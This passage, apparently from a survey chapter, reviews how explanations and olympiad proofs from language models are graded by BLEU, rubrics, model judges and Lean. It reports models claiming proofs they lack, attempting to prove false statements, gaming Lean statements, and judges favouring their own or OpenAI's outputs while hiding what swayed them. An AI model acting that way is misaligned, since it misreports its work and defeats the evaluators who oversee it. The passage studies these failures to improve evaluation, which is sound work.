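| "The girl is a person, and she is not near the pond" | No | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 73 |
| "Somebody is feeding ducks there" | Yes | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same problem appeared in practice on e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues compared the third human explanation of each test pair with the other two, then compared their networks' explanations with the same two:

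| Source of explanations | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.51 | About 90% |
| Network that labels, then explains | 22.40 | 34.68% of those with a correct label |
| Network that explains first | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Network that explains first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |

BLEU ranked the three networks correctly, so it may have some use for comparing similar systems. But the weakest network scored as high as people did, and the strongest scored five points higher, although about a third of its explanations were wrong. A network trained on many explanations tends to produce the most common wording, which probably matches a reference more often than one person's wording matches another's. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and graded the explanations by hand. Newer automatic measures also correlated only weakly with human ratings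 of explanations on VCR.

### Rating explanations by criteria

A rubric replaces the reference text with a list of questions about the explanation. For *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for 3,500 explanations of answers to two commonsense tests, CommonsenseQA and BCOPA. People wrote some of the explanations, including those from CoS-E and ECQA, and GPT-3.5 wrote others. It also polished some of the clumsier human ones, so that good writing alone would not identify a good explanation.

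In Brassard's dissertation, *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs' Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* (2025), five crowd workers rated each explanation on eight criteria. The table shows how well they agreed (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), how well the group agreed when GPT-4o replaced one of them, and how closely GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the majority's.

| Criterion | Five people | Four people and GPT-4o | GPT-4o's correlation with the majority |
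|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Whether it contrasts the options | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Overall quality | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Amount of new information | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Quality of writing | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

People agreed well on which answer an explanation supported, but much less on whether its facts were true. Replacing one person with GPT-4o slightly raised agreement on six of the eight criteria. That doesn't mean GPT-4o rated better than the person it replaced, because a rater who always gives the most typical rating will agree with the group more than most individuals do. The person replaced may also have disagreed with the others because they noticed a mistake.

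Brassard and colleagues also tested smaller groups of raters. The majority vote of three people had a correlation of 0.89 with the vote of all five, while two people and a model reached 0.83. Adding a model to three people slightly lowered the correlation. This comparison favours people, because the smaller groups came from the same five raters whose vote was the standard. Still, Brassard and colleagues recommend using models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

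A more direct test is to edit an explanation and see whether the rating changes. In one of Brassard's examples, "Blowing air is capable of extinguishing candle flame" became "Blowing air does not have the ability to extinguish a candle flame." Brassard kept only the 540 edits that changed people's ratings of the intended criterion. Given the same instructions as the human raters, GPT-4 changed its factual rating for only 61% of the factual edits. It changed its rating of the writing for 33% of the edits that improved the writing, but for 49% of those that added unnecessary information.

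The CUBE dataset uses a stricter rubric based on how teachers mark essays. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, collected about 26,000 explanations from people and six language models. The tasks were commonsense reasoning, spotting logical fallacies, reading comprehension and grading essays. The rubric sorts explanations into three nested types:

| Type | What it must contain | What makes it good |
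|---|---|---|
| Commentary | An action (such as choosing an option) and a reason | Grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence |
| Justification | All of the above, plus evidence | All of the above, plus plausible evidence |
| Argument | All of the above, plus emotional appeals and qualifiers | All of the above, plus a clear stance |

A grader works down the table making yes-or-no decisions and stops at the first failure. Two experts graded 920 of the explanations, and GPT-4o graded those and another 4,140. On a measure designed for the nested types, the experts' agreement was 0.86 for the type and 0.878 for the individual features. GPT-4o's scores were almost as high, at 0.841 and 0.86. However, the models tended to classify explanations as justifications, which were also the most common type, and this may have inflated their agreement. On a second measure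 meant to correct for this, GPT-4o scored 0.476.

Between 97% and 99% of the models' bad commentaries failed on conciseness. If GPT-4o is as weak at recognising unnecessary information here as it was in ACORN, it may miss the most common fault in model-written explanations.

A good rating on this rubric doesn't require a correct answer. On the fallacy task, models tended to produce arguments, the highest type, when their answers were wrong. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric doesn't directly assess the quality of the reasoning. A model trained to score well on the rubric could learn to supply every component without reasoning any better.

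Agreement between models and people depends heavily on what they are judging. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote specific criteria for each professional task, and graders marked whether a response met them. o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.603 and 0.589, respectively). Wang and colleagues' study of compressed models instead asked for general ratings of how trustworthy and coherent e-SNLI explanations were. The model judges mostly agreed with one another, but their correlations with people were weak or negative, and none was statistically significant. The differences in quality were small, which made the task harder.

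### Marking mathematical proofs

Mathematics allows much stricter marking, because experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the models matched top human competitors in contests scored only on the final number.

The olympiad requires full proofs, each worth up to seven points, with partial credit for significant progress. The researchers wrote a marking scheme for each problem from solutions they had checked. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts independently marked every attempt.

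The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

One problem asked for every positive integer *k* that makes a certain expression a whole number in all cases. The answer is every even *k*, which a solver might guess from small cases. A benchmark that marked only the answer would give credit for that guess, but no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven for its proofs. Petrov and colleagues often saw models extend a pattern from small cases without proving it.

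They also tried to replace the experts with three models, which received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. The table shows the total marks, out of 42, that each marker gave to the proofs of five of the eleven models.

| Marked by | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QwQ | o1-pro | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12.6 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
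| o4-mini | 12.0 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 19.6 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 17.1 |

The o3-mini judge gave its highest total to QwQ, whose proofs were nearly worthless, possibly because QwQ's solutions were simple and easy to follow. The judge also gave o3-mini's own proofs almost 22 times the experts' mark. The o4-mini judge was closer to the experts overall but inflated the scores of OpenAI's models by 41.3% relative to the others.

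Both the proofs and the marking have since improved greatly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena evaluation project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 olympiad. On the 2025 Putnam, another proof contest, the official jury gave a system built on DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale a score of 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

For the 2026 olympiad, a jury of models marked the proofs and people then reviewed every mark:

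| Marked by | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, after human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury, before review | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |

Gemini overrated its own proofs, but it overrated Claude's even more, so bias towards its own writing can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4's marks were almost exactly right, but this may be partly due to the procedure, because reviewers who start from a jury's marks are likely to leave borderline ones unchanged.

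Models do worse when someone has hidden an error in a proof that is otherwise correct. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 olympiad and planted faults such as an unjustified use of a lemma. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

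Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gave *i* points and the other gave *j*, and Eᵢⱼ is how often chance would produce that pair of marks. A one-point disagreement has a weight of 1/49, and a seven-point disagreement has a weight of 1.

The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the highest agreement was 0.53. Several models were also far too lenient. Kimi K2.5, for example, marked an average of 2.2 points too high out of seven. The set covers only six problems, but planted faults are a useful test because a proof containing one still looks like a good proof.

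Models that write excellent proofs may also try to prove false statements. MathArena altered statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on the olympiad, avoided claiming a proof only 37.7% of the time. The rate was 71.7% for GPT-5.5 and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant such as Lean would reject all of those false proofs. The model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The score for the explanation therefore doesn't depend on a reader's impression, and length, confidence and familiar phrases don't raise it. A guessed answer or a template with a missing step isn't enough to pass.

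The theorem statement is the main remaining opportunity for gaming. A model could prove something easier than the intended theorem, or use Lean's syntax to change what the statement means. In MathArena's Lean benchmark, a language model translates results from recent papers into Lean and a human expert checks each translation. A tool called Comparator then verifies that the submitted proof is for the original statement.

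In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 proved 17.1% of the benchmark's 41 statements but answered 74.1% of MathArena's research questions that required only a final answer. The questions differed, but formal proofs also take much more work, sometimes thousands of lines of code. *Beyond Benchmarks* expected scores to rise as models and Lean improved. Lean is also stricter than human markers. As Petrov and colleagues note, a small error can invalidate a proof that is mostly correct.

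A valid formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof. A proof found by brute-force search would earn full credit, although Ren and colleagues might count it as cheating if the problem was meant to test something other than search.

Formal checking is hard to extend to commonsense questions because people don't state everything they assume. A formal proof that derived "they are robbing the bank" from the apparent vault in VCR's bank item would need rules, with exceptions, about vaults, guns and what people usually do. A good everyday reason makes its conclusion likely but doesn't guarantee it, so strict checking would reject many good explanations, as Valentino and colleagues found with e-SNLI.

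When an explanation refers to an image, a program could check that a conclusion follows from "there is a vault in the background", but a person or a model must first check whether the image shows a vault. If a model does this, the score again depends on that model's judgement.

### What sways a model judge

Explanations of everyday and visual questions therefore still need a reader, and that reader is often a model. Length is the best-known influence on such judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it as

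length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter one is better

If a judge is right 80% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% of the time when the shorter one is better, it has a length bias of 20 points.

The paper is mainly about judges' related preference for the more informative answer, even if the image contradicts it. In the original test data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy fell almost to chance. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data, so the original result was little evidence that the judges had checked the images.

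Some judges do not reward length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded 50 responses without adding any facts, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter originals. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of specially trained models, but the extra length did not raise their scores.

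Claims of authority can also change a verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked whether a program had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When the researchers added a false warning attributed to an expert screening, the judge again confirmed all 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the program.

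Text that only resembles reasoning may have a similar effect. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes a response stating that the square root of 36 is 7 "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". This has the form of a valid reason, but the calculation is false. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate attempts at persuasion.

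Knowing the correct answer can both help and mislead a judge. Ospanov and colleagues' judges generally did better when given a correct solution, although some small models did worse. But a correct conclusion can distract a judge from the argument, a tendency that *BiasScope* (2026) calls fallacy-oversight bias. Such a judge would give high marks to a circular explanation of the right answer and low marks to a sensible explanation of a wrong one. This is especially damaging for a joint score, because the explanation mark would largely repeat the answer mark.

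These biases resemble annotation artefacts, except that the pattern is in the grader instead of the data. Balancing the test questions doesn't remove a judge's preference for long or confident explanations, and a model can exploit that preference on any benchmark that uses the judge. However, researchers can replace a biased judge without collecting new data. The two problems can also occur together. In the image experiment, the more informative answer was usually right in the validation data, and this artefact hid the judges' bias.

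Reading a judge's reasons is unlikely to expose its biases. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added labels about who had written a response and when. The labels influenced verdicts, but the judges rarely mentioned them and usually cited the quality of the content. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports similar behaviour. This matches the planted-hint result, except that here the grader gives the incomplete explanation. People have biases too, such as the crowd workers' preference for explanations that leaked the answer.

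### Correcting and testing the judges

A simple way to improve a model judge is to have it reason before giving a verdict. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a small Qwen model scored 10 points higher (83.48) on a bias test when it reasoned first.

Checking each step of an argument separately should make a judge less likely to overlook a bad step because the conclusion is correct. However, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that this usually takes more ability than checking the answer. Ospanov and colleagues applied a version of step-by-step checking to the judges' own reasoning. Each judge graded a proof 16 times, and a separate model chose the best grading by scoring each one either as a whole or step by step. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, scoring the steps gave agreement with the experts of 0.45 to 0.50, compared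 with 0.41 for scoring the whole. With the other three judges, it made no consistent difference.

Their own method, MABGrader, was more successful. It has the judge write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair those marks are, concentrating on the most promising ones. Compared with a majority vote of 16 ordinary gradings, it raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, which few everyday questions have.

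Hiding the correct answer prevents a judge from rewarding explanations just because they reach it. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a judge received a question and a model's rationale, without the image or the correct answer, and had to work out the answer from the rationale. Its answers matched those of people doing the same task 83.3% of the time and the model's own answers 94.3% of the time. But this is a simulatability test, so label leakage is again a problem. A rationale that describes an invented detail could also pass, because the judge can't see the image.

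Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models mark 1,000 olympiad proofs, using a correct solution for reference. A proof passed if it earned at least six of the seven points.

| Rule | Agreement with human pass or fail | Share of its passes that people also passed | Share of human passes it found |
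|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 64.0% | 95.3% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three must pass it | 87.9% | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Fail every proof | 65.9% | None passed | 0% |

Requiring all three judges to pass a proof reduced the number of bad proofs that got through, but about one in seven of the remaining passes was still wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, all three would have passed only about three bad proofs, given their separate error rates, but they passed about 45. Some of these were probably borderline, but the judges clearly tended to pass the same bad proofs. An explanation that exploits a weakness the judges share could therefore get past a whole panel.

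The bottom row also shows why raw agreement should be compared with a baseline. A judge that marked every proof as failing, without reading any, would agree with people on almost two thirds of them.

Deliberately flawed explanations test a judge more directly, because the researchers know what it should reject. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), models had to explain how two apparently contradictory sentences could both be true. The judge rejected almost all the explanations designed to sound relevant but explain nothing. *Judging the Judges* paired its padded responses with shortened ones that had lost real content. Claude preferred the complete version 96% of the time, so although it was indifferent to padding, it didn't ignore length and content altogether.

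Such controls are worth including even when a judge agrees well with people. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged whether rationales about persuasive images were grounded in what the images showed. People also accepted 238 of the 247 rationales it accepted, and using it cost about one thirty-fifth as much as using human raters. That supports using it to screen ordinary rationales, but doesn't show how it would judge rationales from a model trained to produce ones it accepts, which may contain faults that were rare in the sample.
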